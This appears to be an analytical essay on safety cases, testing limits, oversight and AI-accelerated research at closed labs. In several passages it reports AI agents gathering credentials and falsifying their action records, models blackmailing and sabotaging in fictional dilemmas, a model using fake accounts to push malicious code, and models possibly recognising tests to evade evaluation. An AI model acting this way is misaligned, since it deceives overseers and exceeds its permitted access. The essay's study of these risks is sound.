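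What happened in July makes this reading more worrying. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might help the group. They also looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked. All this began with an attempt to pass a test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid correction, and the agents' behavior resembles this on a small scale. Anthropic's cases fit that argument less well, because each involved one agent that stuck to its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions.

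The less favourable reading seems to better describe how companies worked in 2026. Outsiders suffered real but limited harm from models they could not use and in some cases had never heard of. But the record doesn't prove that isolation is impossible. Effectively disconnecting the models from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI began training offline only after September. It would be unfair to judge every possible closed laboratory by companies that had not yet taken that step.

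A model can practise offline in an artificial world, but a company that wants it to do real research has to give it real code, data and computers. OpenAI resumed internal use at the same time as training. A laboratory could keep a superintelligence offline even after training and let it communicate only with a few employees, which would greatly reduce what it could do directly. But the laboratory would give up much of the work it had built the system to do, and those employees would still have to decide which of its answers to act on.

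## Can a system be shown to be safe before release?

A laboratory that keeps a superintelligence offline will still eventually have to decide whether to release it. In Britain, companies that run nuclear plants or offshore oil rigs have to justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies have started to adopt the idea. The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September would be of this kind, and Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose. An early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's released models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

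### What a safety case has to contain

"The model is safe" is too vague a claim to defend, since a model that is safe for 50 researchers to use may not be safe for millions of people. A developer has to say who will use the system, with which tools and safeguards, and which outcomes would be unacceptable. It then lists the ways each outcome could happen and gives evidence that each is unlikely enough. It should also say which discoveries would make it withdraw its safety argument, especially if the system keeps learning after release.

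*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes the main arguments that a system will not cause a catastrophe. The simplest, called an inability argument, is that the system is incapable of causing one. To support it, a developer gives the system dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended computer, and shows that it fails even when specialists do their best to help it succeed. The developer also has to rule out that the system failed on purpose.

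In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might be able to cause a catastrophe if left alone, but claims that its safeguards would stop the system. The evidence comes from a red team, a group that plays the attacker and tries to get past the monitors and out of the sandbox. The argument doesn't depend on the system having good motives. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes this cautious approach and assumes that the AI is misaligned.

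In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system would not try to cause a catastrophe, even though it could get past the safeguards and do so. This is the hardest kind of argument to support, because the developer needs to know what the system would do in a situation that is too dangerous to test.

Unfortunately, it is also the argument needed to show that a superintelligence is safe. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail, because both depend on the system's abilities staying below some level. A red team can estimate how good a system's attacks might be only while the team is at least as skilled as the system.

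The safety of a superintelligence could depend heavily on its motives, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of trying if it is able, and a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%. A superintelligence with the same 10% chance of trying might be certain to be able to cause a catastrophe and have a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. Its risk is 1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, which is 18 times as high even though its motives are no worse.

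For very powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues also consider deference, the argument that a system is safe because credible AI advisers judge it to be. A developer relying on this argument would need a good reason to believe the advisers.

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use these arguments, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends returning to the established methods of safety assurance. Engineers normally list the hazards first and then make an argument about each one. A researcher who starts from a favourite argument, such as that the model cannot scheme, could be right about that and still overlook an employee who misuses the model. This problem comes from how people write safety cases, and they can fix it by listing the hazards first.

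### How much testing can show

Most of the evidence in a safety case for today's models comes from tests, so it matters how much a test can establish. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

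(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of runs of n tests would include a failure. Passing 300 tests without a failure puts the rate below about 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests. A single failure in those three million tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

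If customers give the system 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million still allows 100 failures a day. That may be acceptable when a failure means a rude email, but not when it means an attack on a power grid. Companies are also far from running enough tests to establish that rate. Even if the monitor had flagged nothing in the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with Astra, the result would have supported an upper bound of only about one failure in 18,000 tasks.

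The tests also have to be independent. A developer can easily produce three million tests by writing 3,000 scenarios and rewording each one a thousand times. But if the system's behaviour depends on the scenario and not the wording, they count as only 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in a thousand.

Regulators set an even stricter target for airliners, whose systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single test aircraft would have to fly for more than 300,000 years to demonstrate that. Manufacturers instead test the parts separately and use well-understood physics to work out how they could fail together. Nobody understands a language model's billions of weights well enough to do the same.

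All these figures assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it recognises a fraction r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails with probability p whenever it does not suspect a test. Its failure rate during testing is then (1 − r) × p, so a clean run shows only that

p < 3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If the system recognises half of three million tests, the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 500,000. If it recognises 99%, the bound is one in 10,000, and if it recognises them all, there is no bound. Nobody knows what share of tests a real model recognises. Apollo's count of how often Astra mentioned a test is only a rough guide, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, or mention the possibility without acting on it.

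Passing every safety test can increase the estimated chance that a system is deceptive. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 60% chance that its system is safe, a 30% chance that it has faults the tests will reveal, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous but able to pass every test. If the system passes, the second possibility is ruled out. The chance that it is safe rises to 60/70, or 86%, and the chance that it is dangerous and hiding it rises to 10/70, or 14%. More tests of the same kind will never reduce that 14%.

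According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. A safety case could use the improvement as evidence only if it came from better training.

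The bound also fails if the system encounters situations in use that the tests didn't cover. For example, a system might never fail in the tested situations, which make up 99.9% of its eventual use, but fail a tenth of the time in the remaining 0.1%. Its overall failure rate would then be one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound that three million clean tests seemed to establish. Some untested situations turn up only after release, as they did for Epic's sepsis tool. Others are too dangerous to create in a test, especially a real chance for the system to take control from people, which is why Yudkowsky thinks developers get only one try.

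### Whether anyone could prove it safe

A mathematical proof of safety would not depend on how many situations the testers thought of. But Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm people.

The argument builds on Turing's proof that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could correctly determine whether any given program would do harm. For any harmless program T, one could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the procedure could also be used to determine whether T stops. Since no procedure can do that for every T, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it would do harm.

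This is sound, but it has little bearing on what a developer needs. The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, while a developer only has to prove something about the program it wants to release. People can easily prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops will never do anything else. Researchers have also proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The theorem doesn't prevent a company from releasing only systems that come with such a proof, though the company would have to reject some harmless systems because nobody could prove them harmless.

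Another reason not to rely on the theorem is that it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself. Someone could in principle find out which, though not in any practical amount of time. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes how far such results extend, because the standard theorem behind them does not cover every trait a machine might have.

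Proving that a system is safe is difficult in practice because a proof requires an exact statement of what is being proved. Engineers might prove that a sandbox passes no data to the internet, provided the hardware works as designed. To prove that a system's advice will never lead to a disaster, they would need a mathematical definition of disaster and an accurate model of the people who read the advice. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably make the proofs much easier to produce, but a valid proof based on a bad definition would still be falsely reassuring.

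### Judges weaker than what they judge

Without a proof that a system is safe, someone has to judge whether what it does is good. People can do this for an email or a short program. A superintelligence would produce plans, proofs and code that its judges could not fully understand, and if they reward work that only looks good, they will train it to produce more of that.

In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Sutskever studied a small version of the problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human judge. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on questions with correct answers, and then had it answer new questions, some of them wrongly. Next they trained the much stronger GPT-4 on these flawed answers, to see whether it would copy the mistakes or outdo its teacher. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on correct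 answers. They measured success as

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 84%, and a student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 24 of a possible 30 points, or 80%. GPT-4 did nearly this well on standard language tasks when the researchers encouraged it to stay confident in answers that differed from its teacher's. It had presumably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so the teacher only had to show it which task to do. But simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

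Burns and colleagues pointed out that the real problem may be harder. A superhuman model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. GPT-4's training data also included text by people who could do the tasks, but no such text exists for superhuman tasks. GPT-4 also had no reason to mislead its teacher.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to beat a stronger model. In one game, the stronger model hides a weakness in code and the overseer looks for it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent.

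They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, any of which can fail. If three checks each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Across a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was about 52% for debates, 14% for the party game Mafia, 10% for hidden weaknesses in code and 9% for war games, and the rates were lower for larger gaps.

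These are short games, whereas a real overseer could check the same work repeatedly, use better tools or examine the stronger model's internals. The exact percentages may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen in a real laboratory. But a developer that wants to limit the chance of failure to one in a million would need far better oversight, and the gap between people and a superintelligence could be much more than 400 points.

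Poor judgement has already affected the training of commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used the automated judge that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers to choose examples for alignment training. This worked worse than removing the examples in which the model misbehaved. They think the judge, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

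Anthropic has also had Claude look for better ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions this work and describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging". Benchmarks count failures that people already know how to recognise, and a superintelligence might fail in other ways.

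### Whether good behaviour carries over

If nobody can test a system in the most dangerous situations, its developer has to infer how it would behave there from how it behaves elsewhere. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides this problem into four parts. First, the system has to follow instructions in safe situations, where it could not successfully turn against people, and someone has to be able to judge accurately whether it does. Second, it must not be faking this obedience. Third, researchers have to study how its behaviour generalises between safe situations until they are justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions in dangerous ones. Fourth, the instructions it follows in dangerous situations have to forbid turning against people. Carlsmith thinks the fourth part may be comparatively easy and the first three are hard.

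Kutasov and colleagues have some of the best evidence on generalisation. They tested older Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas where the model could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training data.

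However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. This seriously weakens a safety case, because the training improved the score a developer would cite as evidence without making the model much safer in general. The developer also lost a way of detecting the problem.

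Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a less direct method. They trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice but never has to act itself. These conversations reduced the model's misbehaviour in the test as much as a dataset of test-like dilemmas 28 times the size. They also gave the best results in the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

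In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the documents a model is trained on before alignment training can also change what it learns from that training. They trained two models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. This gives developers a new way to influence a model's values. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the barn-painting AI, since the same alignment training was compatible with more than one set of values.

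Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging seven months later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over surprisingly far, from giving advice to taking actions, while Lindsey described how often training fails to carry over. The incidents of 2026 support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic credits these methods with much better alignment in its models since Opus 4.5, but two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, behaved well in fictional dilemmas and still acted recklessly in hacking exercises, breaking into the systems of real organisations.

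Results can also differ between models. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with one of OpenAI's open-weight models but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. So a developer can't assume that a method that worked on its last model will work on the next.

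Seeing a model's reasons for behaving well would help developers, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. For example, Lindsey says that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team has therefore turned to methods that inspect a model's internal activity. If these methods become reliable, they could provide evidence about a model's motives that does not depend on what it writes.

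### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how one company combines such evidence. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. But if a model did have severe, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument about the worst danger therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists.

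Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers designed to be harmful, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each of these on its own makes the danger "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

Whether this works depends on how independent the evidence is. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its model is severely misaligned, and each of the four pieces of evidence is five times as likely to turn out well if the model is not. If all four turn out well and are independent, they reduce the odds of severe misalignment by a factor of 5^4, or 625, and the risk falls to about 0.2%. But if one hidden weakness, such as the model recognising every test, could make all four turn out well, they may be worth little more than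 one piece of evidence, which would leave the risk at about 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, METR reviewed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, in agreement with Anthropic, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

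Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. A reviewer with more access might have found better evidence of alignment, or more problems. Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, thinks the difficulty goes beyond any one report. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

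The agreement between Anthropic and METR rests mostly on an inability argument, the claim that the models are too weak to do serious harm. Such arguments stop holding as models improve, and this one may already be close to failing. METR had much more access for a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from automating AI research was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic has built stronger models since. A company that built a superintelligence could not make an inability argument, and would have to rely on evidence about the system's motives, the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

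## Can safety research keep pace inside a closed laboratory?

A closed laboratory has to find better evidence about its models' motives before the models become capable of serious harm. How long it has depends on the speed of capability research, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research.

### When AI research speeds itself up

I. J. Good expected that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. His argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. Researchers usually make the easy improvements first, and if each new one takes much more work than the last, progress could slow even as the machines get better at finding them.

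Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the two effects in a simple model. They assume that AI can already do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. All further progress then comes from software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips do more research. The model assumes that

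S = c × R^r

- S is the level of the software, measured by how much intellectual work AI can do on the fixed set of chips.
- R is all the research effort that has gone into the software so far.
- c is a constant that sets the units.
- r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles.

For S to double, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Once S has doubled, AI does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, so that doubling the research effort more than doubles S, this factor is below 1 and progress keeps accelerating. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

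The table shows what happens after a first doubling that takes one month.

| r | Time for each doubling | Next four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | Same as the last | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter than the last | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, when AI could already do the work of AI researchers. With r at 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall as the software approached physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

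Eth and Davidson estimate r from the history of several kinds of software, using earlier work by the research group Epoch AI. Their central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as abilities that earlier systems lacked, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess for AI as a whole to between 1 and 4.

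The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Researchers had more chips every year in the periods that these estimates cover. Some of the progress that the model attributes to research effort may have come from the added chips, and that progress might stop if the number of chips were fixed.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson still partly accept the objection, and lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both acceleration and slowdown, so the model makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show that it will happen.

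Training time could also slow the process, since a company that needs months to train each model can't improve its models every few days. It could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, but the models would then improve less. In a later model of this process, Davidson and Houlden also account for how far software is from its limits and for the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel.

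### How fast capability research is moving

No company has automated all of its research yet, but OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its progress. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) reports that until June the company's coding agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November follow-up reports that the median had risen to $2,400 a day by October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

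The agents' success rates are more informative than hours and dollars, which measure effort. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

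People still did most of the high-level planning. In September OpenAI reported that planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the longer tasks that succeeded. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to become, along with computing power, the main limits on progress.

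METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, using interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration probably comes from AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back.

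METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR also warned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to messier ones. This caveat matters especially for safety research, much of which is messy.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated what the doubling would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Her argument, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is that AI must have sped up their work by far more than a factor of two. Part of a model's improvement comes from using more computing power to train it, and AI does not speed that part up. To double overall progress, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better software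 in turn requires both research work and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of software progress ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments).

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, researchers must get four to nine times as much work done for software to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra thinks they may now need to do about ten times as much, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

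Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits her estimate, but staff estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on the use of its models and criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. It also cited its own research showing that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

In Cotra's formula, a tenfold increase in research work makes software progress only about three times as fast, because the need for experiments slows it down. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could weaken that limit by catching bugs before experiments start and stopping experiments once their results are clear.

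Chan and Huamani report that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could do so soon.

Overall progress can double despite these limits, because a company can move much faster if AI handles much of the coding and monitoring while people supply the main ideas. The doubling does not show that AI could keep up the pace alone. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the speed-up compounds, and it may not compound so smoothly while people still have to do the work that AI cannot. Some forecasters have recently been too cautious, however. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

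Anthropic has promised to treat "dramatic acceleration" as a capability threshold, which it defines as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors in November that it might be about to reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Eth and Davidson had suggested, as an example, that companies should not exceed five times the recent pace without special precautions, so Anthropic's threshold is much stricter.

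### What AI can do for safety research

OpenAI hopes the same automation will help with safety, since an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. If AI speeds up capability and safety research equally, there would be less calendar time for safety work, but the same amount would get done.

Safety research might gain even more where it depends more on reading, reasoning and writing code than on huge experiments, because chips limit it less. In Cotra's formula, multiplying research work by nine only triples the speed of software progress, but a project that needed no experiments could go up to nine times as fast.

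AI probably won't speed up all safety work equally. METR warned that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks. If so, AI will help much more with reducing a known fault, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), than with deciding which research plans are worth pursuing. Anthropic already uses Claude for some alignment research, but has found it very hard to measure whether such research succeeds.

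It would also be hard to tell whether an AI had good judgement about research. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of safety proposals and picks the better one in 60 of them.

If the pairs are independent, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it might do little better than guessing. Experts would also have to decide which proposals were better, and they may agree on the wrong ones.

AI can make faster progress on known faults largely because it gets more feedback. If a computer can score a model's sycophancy, an agent can try hundreds of methods overnight and keep the one that scores best. Its developer can also use the scores to train the next agent. But a person has to judge whether a research plan addresses the most important danger, because no computer can score that, and the person may not learn for years whether the judgement was right.

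Test scores give more reliable feedback on capability research than on safety research. A bad idea about how to train a model usually lowers its score, but a bad idea about alignment may raise it, as happened when Anthropic trained a model on cases like its blackmail test. The failure may then appear only once the model has real power, so someone has to judge whether each measurement still reflects the danger.

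OpenAI's agents often failed at writing code for running finished models, even though engineers can test such code, so feedback isn't the whole explanation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast in public models, and that even these are becoming harder to measure.

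Supporters of closed development can point out that much useful safety work is measurable. AI agents can look for holes in a sandbox, test whether monitors catch planted misbehaviour, and fix known faults. This work would strengthen the case that a superintelligence can be controlled, but its developer would also need evidence about its motives, which are much harder to measure.

In September, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". In an essay from the same day, Jakub Pachocki argued that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

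### How long a company would have to wait

An illustration with invented figures shows how a shortage of judgement could turn into a delay. Suppose that building a superintelligence and learning to make it safe would each take 24 months at today's speed. AI then makes research four times as fast, but 30% of the safety work stays at human speed because it depends on people's judgement. The capability work takes 24/4, or 6 months. The safety work takes

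24 × (0.3 + 0.7/4) = 11.4 months.

The company would be able to build the system 5.4 months before it knew how to make it safe. It would have to pause for that long, or slow down its capability work from the start. Either way, it would need a 5.4-month lead over its nearest rival, unless its rivals also paused.

Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Capability work | Safety work | Wait |
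|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 11.4 months | 5.4 months |
| Only 10% of safety work stays at human speed | 6 months | 7.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 50% of safety work stays at human speed | 6 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| AI makes work 10 times as fast | 2.4 months | 8.9 months | 6.5 months |
| 30% of capability work also stays at human speed | 11.4 months | 11.4 months | None |
| Safety would take 48 months at today's speed | 6 months | 22.8 months | 16.8 months |

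Faster AI makes the wait longer, but never longer than the 7.2 months of safety work that people have to do themselves. The wait would also be 7.2 months if AI were only four times as fast but people could not start their share until the system was finished. They might well have to wait until then, since some of the most important questions are about the finished system.

The total amount of safety work needed matters much more than the speed of AI, and nobody knows what that amount is. The example also assumes that the work can succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that, with today's methods, no amount of research on weaker systems is enough. But the example's case with no wait is also possible. OpenAI's agents do little of the high-level planning, which suggests that capability research still depends heavily on people. If it depends on them as much as safety research does, AI gives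 neither kind of research an advantage over the other.

Few companies could safely wait even 5.4 months. Bostrom put the leader's advantage at a few months in early 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The lead among public models can be much shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later, Epoch AI (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with it.

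Both companies have stronger unreleased models, and these comparisons do not show the lead among those. Neither company knows exactly how strong the other's unreleased models are. A laboratory working in secret could be six months ahead and stop too early, or be behind and think it had time to spare.

Automation may also lengthen a lead. Suppose a company is three months ahead and AI makes its research four times as fast, so that it does a year's worth of work at the old pace in those three months. A rival whose AI only doubles its research speed would need six months to do the same work, so the company could wait 5.4 months and stay ahead. This is an argument for closed development, because a company that released its best research model would speed up its rivals' work too. But automation lengthens the lead only if rivals lack comparable models, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem too evenly matched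 for either to rely on that.

A pause also has to cover more than one model. OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But the amount used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease. Its researchers reasonably moved the chips to other work, since the restrictions applied only to Astra. But a company that paused its strongest model in the same way could keep improving its methods for the next one. To gain time for safety research, it would have to restrict all capability work and give the chips to safety researchers.

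### What secrecy does to safety research

A closed laboratory's safety researchers can study its strongest models. Researchers elsewhere have to use models that are months old, and if AI improves twice as fast, the same delay leaves them twice as far behind. A method that works on an older model may fail on the new one, and only the laboratory's staff could find out.

The laboratory could replace outside researchers with thousands of copies of its own model, but the copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would add less than the same number of independent researchers. Suppose each of 101 judges picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if the judges make their mistakes independently, but only 60% of the time if they are copies of one model that all make the same mistakes. Real copies would fall somewhere in between.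 Outside researchers are useful partly because they have different training and habits from the laboratory's staff, so they make different mistakes.

Safety researchers repeat one another's experiments, which is how Samyani and Jozdien found that OpenAI's method of rewarding good traits worked less well on some other models. A closed laboratory that published neither its methods nor its models would have to repeat its own experiments, and its staff might have less reason than an outsider to look for a failure.

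METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why companies keep even safety-relevant research secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern was legitimate, because a description of how AI speeds up research partly explains how to do it. But METR says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and its own team disagreed about some of it. Other researchers could have helped interpret the evidence if they had been able to see it.

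In return for these losses, staff at a laboratory with no customers can work on safety without preparing product launches, and the laboratory does not need to use its chips to serve customers. Safe Superintelligence gives this freedom as one reason for its promise that safety will always stay ahead. Its value depends on how badly product work interferes with safety research, and OpenAI's Superalignment team provides some evidence of that.

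### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it on a very large scale to do most of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

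OpenAI's Superalignment team produced useful research, including an experiment in which GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. But in May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

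Fortune reported that month, citing its sources, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to having the promised 20% of computing power. The company had not made clear how it would calculate the share, or whether the team would get the same amount each year.

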